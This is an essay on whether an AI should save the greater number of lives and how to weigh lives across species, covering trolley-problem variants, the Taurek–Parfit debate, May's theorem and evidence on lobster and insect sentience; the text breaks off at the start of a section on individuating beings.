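# Counting lives by number as a policy for an AI, and the moral weight of different species

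## The cat, the lobsters and the terms of the question

A head count is the policy of saving the greater number of lives, with each life counting as one whatever its species. It is about the simplest rule for a person or machine that cannot save everyone. Most people accept something like it when the lives are those of human strangers. Its results start to look odd when the lives belong to different species, as in an example from a web game.

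The developer Neal Agarwal released the game, *Absurd Trolley Problems*, in July 2022. Each level shows a cartoon trolley, usually with a lever and a second track, and the player chooses what to do. In the seventh level, "Levels of sentience", the trolley is heading towards five lobsters, and pulling the lever would send it over a cat instead. Know Your Meme's *Test Your Touch With Humanity In 'Absurd Trolley Problems' Browser Game* (2022) singled out this case when the game appeared. If only the number of lives matters, the player should pull the lever, because one animal then dies instead of five, but many people hesitate. When the website Opper put the case to five language models in 2026, four declined to pull the lever, although all 33 models that Opper tested on a choice between five people and one had pulled it.

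At the end of the game, players learn their "kill count", as Motherboard noted when it interviewed Agarwal. The five lobsters add five to that total and the cat adds one, so sparing the cat makes a player's score worse by four. In a thread headed *Absurd Trolley Problems* on the forum Tildes, one player replayed the game, always choosing fewer deaths or less destruction, and finished on 29, which seemed to be roughly the lowest possible total.

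### The trolley problem

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original case in 1967, in a paper on abortion and the doctrine of double effect. Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it and named it the trolley problem. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reproduces one of Thomson's versions as a test item for language models. In this version, you are driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. Five workmen are on the track ahead and cannot get off in time. You can save them by turning onto a spur, but this will kill one workman there. Thomson asks whether turning is morally permissible. Agarwal's game replaces the driver with a bystander at a lever, and its question is "What do you do?" This is slightly different from Thomson's question, because both actions can be permissible while the player can take only one.

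*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) explains that philosophers devised such dilemmas because the major ethical theories lead to different conclusions about them. For a utilitarian, whether an act is permissible depends on its expected outcome, and one death is a better outcome than five. A theory with a strict rule against killing may still forbid pulling the lever. The public mostly agrees with the utilitarian in the basic case. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the game's vote totals as of June 2025. Of about 15.3 million votes on five people against one, 73% were for pulling the lever. The share fell to 68% when there were four people on the side track instead of one.

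That second figure is a small warning about reading the votes as head counts. A player in the Tildes thread pointed out that anyone who simply minimizes deaths should answer the two levels alike, since one and four are both less than five. Some players evidently care about the size of the gain, or about how many people they themselves would be killing. (Slightly fewer people voted on the second level, so the two groups do not match exactly.)

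Killing complicates Agarwal's case in a way that has nothing to do with species. Pulling the lever kills the cat, while leaving it alone lets the lobsters die, and many people think killing is worse than letting die. A pure rescue choice avoids this complication. Suppose a restaurant is on fire and a firefighter has time to carry out either a tank of five lobsters or the owner's cat. All the animals will die without her help, and she kills none of them whichever she chooses. If she takes the cat, her reason has to be something about cats and lobsters (or about the owner). If she refuses to pull the lever in Agarwal's case, her reason could be the same, or it could be a reluctance to kill any animal.

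Swapping the animals, so that the cat is in the trolley's path and the five lobsters are on the side track, helps to tell these reasons apart. A player who still leaves the lever alone probably objects to intervening, while one who now pulls it, killing five lobsters to save a cat, must value the cat more than the five lobsters. A policy of counting lives gives the same answer in the fire and in both layouts of the track, because it depends only on who lives and who dies.

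### Head counts and weighted counts

Counting policies share a general form. Let A and B be two groups of beings, only one of which the chooser can save. Give each being *i* a weight *w*(*i*), a number that is zero or greater. Then add up the weights in each group and save the group with the larger sum:

save A if Σ *w*(*i*) over A > Σ *w*(*i*) over B.

A weighted count is a policy of giving each life a weight, adding up the weights on each side, and saving the side with the larger sum. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles both sums and leaves the decision unchanged. The unit is therefore a matter of convenience. Writers on the subject usually set a human at 1, but in a case without humans it is easier to set the cat at 1.

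A head count has the same form, with *w* = 1 for every being that the policy counts and *w* = 0 for everything else. Using it means judging that all the creatures counted are worth the same and that all others are worth nothing. In the lobster case, the result depends on which creatures are counted. If only humans count, both tracks score zero and the policy favors neither. If all mammals count, the cat's track scores one and the lobsters' track scores zero, so the policy favors saving the cat. It favors pulling the lever only if crustaceans count too, because the lobsters then outnumber the cat five to one.

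With the cat at 1, the arithmetic for three possible weights of a lobster runs as follows.

| Weight of one lobster | Sum for five lobsters | Sum for the cat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Pull: save the lobsters |
| 1/5 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 1/20 | 1/4 | 1 | Do not pull: save the cat |

These weights were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not research estimates. The first row is the head count. The other two show that settling this case with a weighted count requires knowing only whether a lobster's moral weight is above or below a fifth of a cat's.

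More generally, *n* lobsters outweigh a cat when *n* × *w*(lobster) > *w*(cat), or equivalently when *n* > *w*(cat)/*w*(lobster). That ratio is the exchange rate, the number of lives of one species that the policy treats as equal to one life of another. In the last row it is 20, so the policy would not kill the cat to save five lobsters, or even nineteen, but it would to save twenty-one. A lower weight for lobsters raises the number needed to outweigh the cat, but as long as the weight is above zero, enough lobsters will outweigh it.

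### Three tests of coherence

Whether a policy is coherent is a narrower question than whether it is right. A coherent policy is consistent across choices, has definite inputs, and fits the reasons its supporters give for it.

Contradiction is the easiest fault to see. Suppose a policy saves a cat rather than five lobsters, five lobsters rather than a hen, and a hen rather than a cat. No set of weights could produce those choices, because the first two require the cat to count for more than the hen, and the third requires the reverse. Head counts and weighted counts both avoid this contradiction as long as the weights stay the same from case to case, because they give each option a numerical total, and numbers have an order.

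Language models have answered the lobster case inconsistently. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), mainly a security analysis of Apple's AI service, includes a July 2025 experiment with Apple's own model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. All four sent the trolley over the cat to save five lobsters. When told that the cat's name was Henry, all four let the trolley run over the lobsters. A weighted count of lives could give both answers only if the name alone added to the cat's weight.

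A policy that takes owners into account needs an estimate for both cats. The named cat probably has an owner, whose grief might help reconcile the two answers, but the unnamed cat may well have an owner too. The study lists only one answer per model for each wording, so chance may have contributed to the switch, though it would be surprising if chance moved all four models the same way.

Definite inputs are harder to supply than they seem. "Save the greater number" is incomplete until someone has decided what to count, and the three head counts above show how much the result can depend on that decision. A weighted count needs the same list of beings and a weight for each. If the best available evidence places a lobster's weight somewhere between a twentieth and a third of a cat's, then the total for five lobsters lies between 0.25 and about 1.67, a range that includes the cat's 1. Choosing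 between them under this policy therefore also requires a rule for acting on uncertain weights.

A policy can pass both of these tests and still be silly. Suppose someone proposed to weigh animals by their number of legs. A lobster has ten, counting the claws, and a cat has four, so the five lobsters would outweigh the cat by fifty to four. The rule is consistent and anyone can apply it, but legs have nothing to do with any reason for saving lives. Requiring a policy to fit its own justification should exclude this rule, and the same requirement applies to serious proposals. If the reason for saving the greater number is that more deaths mean a greater loss of good experience, then counting a lobster and a cat as one each assumes that both lose the same amount of it when they die. If the reason is that every animal has an equal claim to its life, equal weights follow directly, but the equal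 claim itself needs defending.

None of the tests depends on whether a verdict feels acceptable. A policy of counting all animals equally would require running a trolley over one human to save two lobsters. Almost everyone would reject that verdict, but it is consistent with the rest of the policy. Another player in the Tildes thread complained that people often treat a moral theory as refuted when they have only shown that its conclusions are uncomfortable. This seems correct as a point about coherence. Discomfort can still be evidence, though, because a consistent policy can be wrong, and a shocking verdict is a good reason to check whether the policy's justification supports it.

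### Why a machine needs the answer in full

People mostly manage without this precision. In 2014 a truck driver lost his brakes on a hill in Ithaca, New York, and had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* recounts the accident, which Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman use in their book *Driverless* as an example of what the designers of self-driving cars must prepare for. The driver made one choice, under pressure, and needed no view about any other case, but a designer who writes a rule for such choices does so in advance, for every vehicle that will run the software.

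The public may also hold a company to its rule before any accident happens. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019) records that this happened to Mercedes-Benz in 2016, when news stories seized on a representative's remark about whom the company's future self-driving cars would prioritize.

A machine applies one rule to many cases, so a small difference in the rule affects many decisions. If two designers agree about everything except the value of a lobster, which one sets at a quarter of a cat and the other at a twentieth, their machines will act differently in every choice between one cat and five to nineteen lobsters. The designer also has to specify what the machine does in a tie. "Either is permissible" is not a usable instruction, because if the program returns no answer, the trolley stays on course and the lobsters die.

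### Basic terms

Philosophers use some of the words in this debate more strictly than people do in everyday speech. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. The cat is a moral patient if harming it is bad for the cat's sake, apart from any distress to its owner. Moral patients are the beings that should get a weight above zero.

An animal is usually included among them if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) defines sentience as "the capacity for valenced experiential states". An animal that reacts to damage without feeling anything would not be sentient in this sense. The title of Agarwal's level suggests that sentience comes in degrees, which the definition leaves open.

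Moral weight is how much one individual's life or welfare counts in a choice, relative to a human's. *w*(*i*) stands for this quantity, apart from the choice of unit. Adding the weights together is a case of aggregation, which means combining the gains and losses of different individuals into one total. A welfare range is narrower than a moral weight. It is the distance between the best and worst states an individual can be in at a given time, again usually relative to a human's. A lobster's welfare range describes how good or bad a moment can be for it, but leaves out how many more moments it would have had if the trolley had gone the other way.

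## Why more people should count for more

Counting lives among human strangers avoids the problem of how to weigh one life against another, since hardly anyone thinks that one stranger's life is worth a fraction of another's. If saving the greater number is justified anywhere, it should be justified here, but philosophers have disputed it for about fifty years.

The modern debate began with the philosopher John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), which took up another of Philippa Foot's cases. You have a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think you should save the five unless there is some special reason not to. Taurek disagreed. If he had no particular attachment to any of the six, he would flip a coin, which would give each a 50% chance of survival. He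 would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

### Losses to someone

People who favor saving the five usually say that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagined David replying, "Worse for whom?" Each outcome is worse for whoever dies in it. Taurek could find no satisfactory meaning in the further claim that one outcome is simply worse, without being worse for anybody in particular.

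Suppose David owns the drug. Taurek thought that David would wrong nobody by taking it himself, and that it would be absurd to tell him to die because five lives contain a larger sum of happiness than one. He also thought that if David may choose to save himself, a third party with no special obligations may choose to save David too.

Taurek doubted that there was any such sum. Each of the five stands to lose his life, and his loss is no greater because four other people lose theirs. Nobody suffers a loss five times as large as David's, just as a crowd of people with minor headaches need not include anyone with a migraine. If Taurek could save either five objects or one from a fire, and valued all six equally, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. But a person's loss matters to Taurek because of what it means to that person, so he compares people's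 losses one individual at a time.

Taurek did allow some policies of saving the greater number. In one example, a volcano threatens an island where most people are at the north end and a few are at the south end, and there is one rescue ship. Taurek accepted that the captain may have a duty to go north if the islanders share the ship and would all have agreed to that policy beforehand. An islander who does not know where he will be during an eruption has the best chance of rescue if the ship goes to the larger group. This justification fails if a minority lives permanently in the south, because those people know in advance that the policy works against them. The exception is relevant to machines because their designers also choose policies in advance.

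### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David's permission applies only to David. Many people think that you may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that you may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life when you would lose nothing by either rescue. Taurek accepted that conclusion too, but few people would.

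Parfit also defended adding losses together. If you have fifty headaches over a year, you suffer more than if you have one, although you never feel all fifty at once. So it makes sense to speak of a "sum of suffering" within a single life, and Parfit saw no reason why it should stop making sense when the headaches belong to fifty people. Comparisons of suffering are rough, both between people and within one life.

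Parfit granted that there is some case for flipping a coin to give everyone an equal chance, but he thought that the deaths of five people outweighed it. Taurek had claimed that a policy of saving the larger number shows no more equal concern than one of saving people in order of IQ. Parfit replied that saving the larger number does give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Much of the later debate is about whether the second sentence follows from the first.

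### The balancing argument

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding up people's losses, that it does follow. Their argument is easiest to see with three people, called Al, Bob and Cait in Daniel Muñoz's *Each Counts for One* (2024).

1. Al is on one sinking boat and Bob is on another. A rescuer can reach only one boat. Her reasons for saving each man are equally strong, so they balance.
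2. Now put Cait on Bob's boat. She also gives the rescuer a reason to save her, as strong as the other two.
3. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, she acts exactly as she would have acted without Cait there. Cait's life has made no difference.
4. Equal concern requires that each person's life make a difference.
5. Cait must therefore break the tie, and the rescuer should save Bob and Cait.

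The method extends to larger groups. In the drug case, David balances one of the five, and the remaining four decide the matter.

Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this is aggregation after all. Cait's claim is no stronger than Al's, so it can defeat Al's only when combined with Bob's. In *How the numbers count* (2016), Jan Gertken traces the problem to the premise that a larger number of equally strong reasons makes a stronger case overall. Someone who refuses to combine different people's claims has no obvious reason to accept that premise.

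Cait does count for something on Taurek's view. If she were the only person who needed help, the rescuer would have to save her. If the rescuer could save both her and Bob, saving only Bob would be wrong.

Gertken accepts that the balancing argument combines claims and defends it anyway. To judge that saving a child's life is more important than sparing somebody else a headache, you have to compare the strength of two people's reasons and ignore whose they are. Adding reasons together also ignores whose they are, so anyone who allows the comparison but rejects the addition needs a special objection to it. This seems a good defense of aggregation, but it abandons the original hope of justifying saving the greater number without aggregation.

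### The charge of inconsistency

Taurek's critics have also looked for a contradiction in his view. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* (2004), Otsuka tests the position of a "numbers skeptic" who considers claims one person at a time. The skeptic thinks you should save one person from a serious harm rather than another from a clearly smaller harm, and that you should never let someone die when that would help no one. She denies only that you must save the larger of two separate groups when everyone faces the same harm.

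The skeptic can answer Otsuka's opening case consistently. A drug can save any one of three patients, Al, Bob and Cait. You are about to give it to Al when you find an herb that makes it strong enough for two. You should now save two people, because saving Al alone would needlessly let someone else die. But if the only pair you can save then becomes Bob and Cait, the skeptic again permits you to save Al alone. It is odd that this becomes permissible again once you can no longer save Al with someone else, but her reason is that nobody else would now die needlessly if you saved him.

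Yishai Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) presents a more damaging case, with three pills. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs. For three of them, A, B and C, one pill restores both arms, and further pills do nothing. The fourth, Susan, regains one limb for each pill she takes.

| How you divide the pills | Gains for A, B and C | Gain for Susan |
|---|---|---|
| One each to A, B and C | Both arms for all three | None |
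| One each to A and B, one to Susan | Both arms for two people | One arm |
| One to A, two to Susan | Both arms for one person | Both arms |
| Three to Susan | None | Both arms and a leg |

Each step down the table denies somebody two limbs in order to give Susan one more, so the skeptic should prefer every row to the row below it. But she also prefers the bottom row to the top one, because Susan would regain three limbs, nobody in the other group would regain more than two, and the skeptic does not combine the claims of A, B and C. Her preferences therefore run in a circle, like the earlier choices among a cat, five lobsters and a hen, and whatever she does with the pills, she thinks that she should have done something else. Adding the restored limbs avoids the circle, because the totals from top to bottom are six, five, four and three.

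Kirsten Meyer replies that the skeptic need not rank the rows. She argues that all four people start out equally badly off and all stand to gain something serious, so none has a stronger claim and the skeptic can choose by chance. Cohen answers with a case from *Star Trek*. Spock and Uhura are falling into separate volcanoes, and Captain Kirk can save only one. Burning would cause the half-Vulcan Spock far more suffering than the human Uhura. Both harms are serious, but Cohen thinks Kirk should clearly save Spock. If the skeptic agrees that the size of a serious harm matters, Cohen can construct another circle.

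The charge has limits, because Otsuka concedes that ordinary moral judgment may also be circular. He describes 26 buttons. The first spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain. Each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until the last spares about 34 million people an afternoon of the mildest pain. Most people would prefer each button to the one before it, yet prefer the first to the last. Otsuka suspects that a small revision could remove this circle, because it depends on a long series of tiny differences, while the skeptic's circle has only four steps. A policy that adds up pain also avoids the circle, but it may have to let one person's excruciating pain continue to prevent enough mild pains. Limited aggregation is an attempt to avoid that conclusion by letting numbers count only among losses of similar size.

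### Lotteries

Cohen concludes that the numbers must count for something, which allows for positions between tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. One is a weighted lottery, which gives the larger group a better chance but no guarantee. *Save the Five*, a recent reply to Taurek, describes a version by Jens Timmermann. One of the six people in the drug case is picked at random, and if that person is one of the five, all five get the drug. This gives the five a 5/6 chance of survival and David a 1/6 chance.

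The weighted lottery and the fair coin both give David a chance of being saved, but they lose more people on average than a head count does. A head count always loses one person. The weighted lottery has a five-in-six chance of losing one person and a one-in-six chance of losing five, an average of about 1.67 deaths. A fair coin loses three people on average.

Some philosophers would accept more deaths to give everyone an equal chance of being saved, but only when the difference in numbers is small. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006), Rob Lawlor rejects the claim that numbers do not count, but suggests that a coin toss may be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, because the value of equal chances could outweigh one additional life.

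A lottery is a definite rule that a machine could easily run. But if the lottery includes different species, its designer has to decide how many tickets each animal gets. Giving the cat and each lobster one ticket treats them as equals, while giving the cat twenty gives it twenty times the weight of a lobster.

### Majority rule

Muñoz approaches the dispute through social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences combine into a group decision. Saving the greater number works like majority rule. Suppose you can save either Al alone or both Bob and Cait. Each prefers the option in which they survive, so saving Bob and Cait wins by two votes to one.

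In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four axioms.

- **Decisiveness.** The rule always gives a result, even if the result is a tie. It cannot fall silent when Al is on one side and Bob and Cait are on the other.
- **Anonymity.** The result does not depend on who holds which preference. If Al and Bob trade places, the choice is between Bob alone and the pair of Al and Cait, and the pair still wins.
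- **Neutrality.** The rule does not favor either option in advance. If all three people reverse their votes, the result reverses too. A rule that favored leaving a trolley on its course would violate this axiom.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If the options are tied and one person moves towards one of them, that option wins. With Al against Bob and Cait safely on shore, there is a tie. Once Cait is in danger on Bob's boat, saving Bob and Cait wins. (The axiom also says that a vote moving towards the leading option cannot cost it the lead.)

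The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers. If everyone reverses their vote, the numbers stay the same, so anonymity requires the same result as before, but neutrality requires the opposite one. Only a tie satisfies both, and decisiveness guarantees that there is a result. By responsiveness, a side that then gains one extra vote wins, and further votes keep it ahead, which is majority rule.

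### What equality leaves open

Muñoz uses the axioms to locate the disagreement between Taurek and Parfit. He compares Taurek's view to unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everybody prefers it. Al does not prefer that you save Bob and Cait, so the preference is not unanimous, and you may save either him or them. Muñoz points out that Taurek said only that he *would* toss a coin here, not that a toss is required, as some readers think.

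Unanimity rule is anonymous because everybody has the same veto, so it makes no difference whether the person outnumbered is Al, Bob or Cait. It is also neutral, and it is decisive in May's sense because any disagreement results in a tie. It lacks only responsiveness, since if Al and Bob are tied and Cait joins Bob, the result is still a tie.

The balancing argument relies on the missing axiom, responsiveness, in requiring that Cait make a difference. Muñoz argues that equality does not require this axiom. A two-thirds majority rule is not responsive, because one more vote may not be enough to break a tie, yet it gives no voter more power than another. Majority rule gives each person more power to break ties, and unanimity rule gives each person more power to create them, but both treat people as equals. Equality implies anonymity, but the conclusion that more people should count for more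 also depends on responsiveness.

Kamm has another argument that does not appeal to breaking ties. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and worse for nobody. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al. Saving Bob and Cait must therefore be better than saving only Al. Muñoz replies that Taurek can reject the second step. Al's death and Bob's death may be "on a par", meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways, as losses to different people. If so, one cannot be substituted for the other in a comparison. Kamm's argument works only if lives are interchangeable in value, which Taurek denies.

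Muñoz finds Taurek's own position almost impossible to believe, but he conjectures that no argument from premises both sides could accept can settle whether numbers count.

*Save the Five* challenges that conjecture. Suppose the roll of a die has determined which one of six strangers is on a small island and which five are on a larger one. You have one ship and do not know who is where. Each person has a 5/6 chance of survival if you send the ship to the larger island and a 1/6 chance if you send it to the smaller one. The paper first considers each person separately, as though you could choose either chance for them without affecting anyone else. It seems clear that you should choose the better chance every time, and making that choice for all six amounts to saving the five.

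Taurek's defenders could say that the situation changes once you know who is alone on the small island. *Save the Five* responds that learning that the person's surname comes second in the alphabet surely would not cancel your duty to the five, and seeing a photograph would hardly matter more. The paper allows that deep acquaintance with all six people might make a difference, but this would limit Taurek's view to a few unusual rescues. A determined skeptic can still deny that choices which are right separately must be right together, but that is hard to accept, and the case for saving the greater number looks strong in ordinary rescues of strangers.

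### Swapping a cat and a lobster

All of these arguments set aside differences between individuals. Gertken stipulates that there are no morally relevant differences, and Cohen stipulates that everyone has the same moral status. Muñoz says that counting lives matches majority rule only when each person has the same at stake and the rescuer has no special obligations. These conditions are reasonable for six strangers, but applying them to five lobsters and a cat assumes that a lobster and a cat have the same moral status and the same at stake, which is what is in dispute.

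If a die roll had decided which of the six animals was alone in the island case, sending the ship to the larger island would give each animal a 5/6 chance of rescue, and any policy that gives every animal positive weight would recommend it. In Agarwal's game, however, the player knows that the lone animal is the cat. The player should still save the lobsters if species matters no more than a surname, but the argument no longer applies if it matters more.

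A weighted count resembles a shareholders' meeting, where some voters have more shares than others. As long as every weight is above zero, it satisfies three of May's axioms:

- It is decisive, because one total is larger or the two are equal.
- It is neutral, because the verdict follows the animals if they change tracks.
- It is responsive, because any additional animal breaks a tie. If a lobster has a fifth of a cat's weight, five lobsters tie with one cat, and a sixth lobster decides the matter.

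Only anonymity fails under the weighted count. If the cat has a weight of 1 and each lobster has a weight of 1/20, the cat outweighs the five lobsters by 1 to 0.25. If the cat then trades places with one of the lobsters, the group of five has a total of 1.2 and the lone lobster has 0.05, so the larger group now wins. Under a head count, the larger group wins both before and after the trade. Trading one lobster for another doesn't change the weighted result, so anonymity still holds within each species as long as its members share a weight.

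Formal consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer a head count to a weighted one, and it doesn't show that any particular weights are fair. A rule that gave Al three votes and Bob and Cait one each would satisfy the same three axioms, and Al would win every time. This is favoritism, because nothing about Al justifies the extra votes. Someone who gives a cat more weight than a lobster needs to point to a difference between them that justifies it.

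Cohen's volcano case suggests one way to justify giving species different weights. Kirk saves Spock rather than Uhura because Spock, a half-Vulcan, would suffer more, and few people would call this unfair to Uhura. Similarly, a cat might lose more than a lobster does when it dies. The weights would then measure the size of each loss, and a lobster that stood to lose as much as a cat would count for as much. Saying that a cat's loss matters more than an equal loss to a lobster is a different and more controversial claim. Weights based on individual capacities also raise an awkward question about human equality, because people differ in their capacities too.

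Otsuka's skeptic, who rejects aggregation, compares one loss with another and favors the larger when the difference is clear. If a cat would lose clearly more than any single lobster, she should save the cat from the trolley rather than toss a coin, whether there are five lobsters on the other track or five million.

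## Which beings are counted, and what counts as one

Counting lives requires knowing which beings count and how to tell one being from two. The philosophers who argued about David and the five didn't have to ask either question, but both are difficult with other species.

### Four possible lists

The broadest count includes every organism. Some traditions extend moral concern that far. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026) cites the Jain principle of ahimsa, or non-violence toward all living beings. A person can practice ahimsa without counting lives, but under a policy that counts them, bacteria would dominate every total. A cat's gut holds more bacteria than there are people on Earth. Lobsters have gut bacteria too, so the trolley case would depend on which track had more of them. The policy would also rule out antibiotics, which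 kill billions of bacteria to save one patient. Plants raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since weeding a flower bed would count as a greater loss of life than most murders.

The shortest list of beings to count includes only humans. It is easy to apply, but it implies that a firefighter who has got every person out of a burning restaurant and has time to spare has no reason to go back for a cat. Few people believe that, even among those who would always save a human first.

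A list of all vertebrates includes the cat and leaves out the lobsters. A backbone is easy to check for, but like the number of legs, it has no obvious connection with any reason for saving a life. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses, which the list leaves out because they have no backbone. The list does include fish, though some scientists still doubt that fish feel anything.

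Sentience fits the usual reasons for saving lives much better. If death is bad because it takes away good experiences, it can be bad only for a being that has experiences. But nobody can observe another animal's feelings directly, so which animals are counted depends on how much evidence of sentience is required.

British law defines "animal" in several ways. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*, updated in April 2026, compares ten pieces of legislation. In the Animal Welfare Act 2006, "animal" means a vertebrate other than a human. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 adds cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapod crustaceans (such as lobsters, crabs and shrimps), and lets ministers add other invertebrates with Parliament's approval. Neither Act requires anyone to save the greater number. But if an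 AI had to kill either one cat or several crabs and chose by head count, it would spare the cat under the 2006 definition, which excludes crabs, and kill it under the 2022 one, which includes them.

### Where sentience begins

The evidence that cats are sentient is about as strong as it can be for an animal that cannot talk. The neocortex is the part of the human brain most closely linked to experience, and other mammals have one with the same six-layered organization. Birch and colleagues say there is near-total scientific consensus that mammals are sentient.

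Lobster brains are too different for this kind of comparison, so in a review sponsored by the British government, the team drew up eight criteria and rated their confidence that each group of animals met them.

| Criterion | Clawed lobsters and crayfish | Spiny lobsters | True crabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors (receptors for harmful stimuli) | High | High | High |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high |
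| Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Low | Low | Low |
| Drugs or natural brain chemicals alter responses to harm, as they would if the animal felt pain | Very high | Low | Very high |
| Trading off harm against reward | Low | Low | Low |
| Flexible protection of an injured part | Low | Low | Very high |
| Learning to associate harm with other things | Medium | Medium | High |
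| Valuing painkillers when injured | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The team graded the evidence of sentience as "very strong" if an animal met at least seven criteria with high or very high confidence, "strong" if it met five and "substantial" if it met three. Octopuses meet seven, true crabs five and clawed lobsters three. A low rating means the evidence is thin, and the team found no criterion that any of these animals clearly failed. The team recommended that British law treat all decapods as sentient, which it now does.

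Some of the high ratings rest on indirect evidence. Recordings from crayfish antennae showed no consistent response to acid or alkali, though hot water did increase activity. The case for nociceptors depends more on genes. Clawed lobsters have versions of several genes that help other animals detect harm, including one called "painless" because fruit flies without it stop avoiding harmful stimuli. The drug evidence is more striking. Crayfish that have received electric shocks avoid the bright parts of a maze but explore them again when given an anti-anxiety drug, which a simple reflex would not explain.

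*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) concludes that many experiments on decapods are consistent with pain but do not prove it. Crustaceans show no sign of responding to cold or to capsaicin, the hot chemical in chili peppers, and morphine does not seem to relieve pain in them. Because the case for crabs relied partly on opioid experiments, the doubt about morphine weakens it more than the case for lobsters. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2025) acknowledges that scientists still disagree about whether decapods are sentient.

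Insects are more contentious. New York University's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) asserts "strong scientific support" for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including decapods and insects. Andrews, one of the organizers, calls this "fairly conservative" in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, and Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reported it as a new consensus. An opinion article in The Transmitter, which put the number of signatories at 480, called the Declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the Declaration relies on a confused idea of consciousness, though he thinks it obvious that animals have sensations and that this already calls for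 humane treatment.

The Declaration's phrase "realistic possibility" is modest, because it can describe a chance well below even. Later reviews are also cautious. *Honeybee Sentience* (2025) reports that bees groom their wounds and weigh harm against reward, but does not treat this as proof that they feel pain. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) describes male fruit flies that seek out alcohol after being unable to mate, but notes that no insect can report an emotion.

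The evidence is weaker still for nematodes, which are tiny roundworms. They have nociceptors, but Birch and colleagues warn that an animal could easily have these without feeling anything. The team did not review jellyfish, which have no central nervous system, but suspected they would clearly fail the criteria. Bacteria and plants have no neurons. They respond to damage, but something can do that without feeling anything. The criteria were designed for animals with nervous systems, so an organism that fails them could still have some unfamiliar kind of feeling, though nothing in this research suggests that any does.

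Researchers also know less about some animals because they have studied them less. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* looked for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species and found less information about most invertebrates than about land vertebrates. It found very few negative results for any species, partly because positive results are easier to publish.

### Lobsters have brains

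People often dismiss the question of whether lobsters count by saying they have no brain. Gigafact's *Do lobsters have brains?* (2025), a fact-checking brief, says they have no "centralized brain", only 15 clusters of nerve cells called ganglia. It cites the University of Maine Lobster Institute's *Anatomy & Biology*, which says lobsters lack complex brains like those of vertebrates but have a main ganglion between their eyes.

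That ganglion is the lobster's brain. *Morphology of the Brain of Crayfish, Crabs, and Spiny Lobsters* (Sandeman, Sandeman and colleagues) uses the word for the same structure in related animals, and *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus* (Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the Norway lobster. The brain has three connected regions, which handle vision, smell, touch and other senses, and large lobes that combine the information. NeuroDojo's *What defines a brain?* (2018), by a researcher who studied crustacean neurons, argues that it meets any reasonable definition because it is a single large cluster of neurons, lies in the head near the sense organs, and coordinates behavior. A lobster has more of its nervous system outside its brain than a cat does, but this difference does not settle whether the lobster feels pain.

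### The jump at the threshold

Suppose *s* measures the evidence that a being is sentient, and the list includes every being whose score reaches a threshold *t*. The threshold then decides which beings get the head count's weight of one:

*w* = 1 if *s* ≥ *t*, and *w* = 0 if *s* < *t*.

A being's weight jumps from zero to that of a human at the threshold *t*. Moving *t* changes which animals are on each side of the jump, but not the size of the jump.

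In the table above, a threshold of "substantial" evidence includes clawed lobsters but excludes spiny lobsters, which have high ratings on only two criteria. Five clawed lobsters would then outnumber the cat five to one, but five spiny lobsters would count as zero. The two columns differ only because too few drug experiments have been done on spiny lobsters. One good experiment could raise a spiny lobster's count from zero to one, the same as a human's. Birch and colleagues recommended against dividing the decapods in this way because it would favor the species that laboratories happen to study.

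Thresholds do less damage in law. When Parliament included lobsters in the 2022 Act, it gave a committee the job of checking whether government policy considers their welfare, but it didn't require anyone to treat a lobster as the equal of a person.

Someone might defend counting every sentient being as one and every other being as zero with two claims. The first is that sentience is all-or-nothing, which would justify giving some weight to every sentient being and none to the rest. The second is that every sentient being has an equal right to its life, which is needed to explain why a creature with the faintest feelings should count as one. The policy could instead reduce an animal's weight according to the chance that it is not sentient, but it would then be a weighted count.

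### Telling one from two

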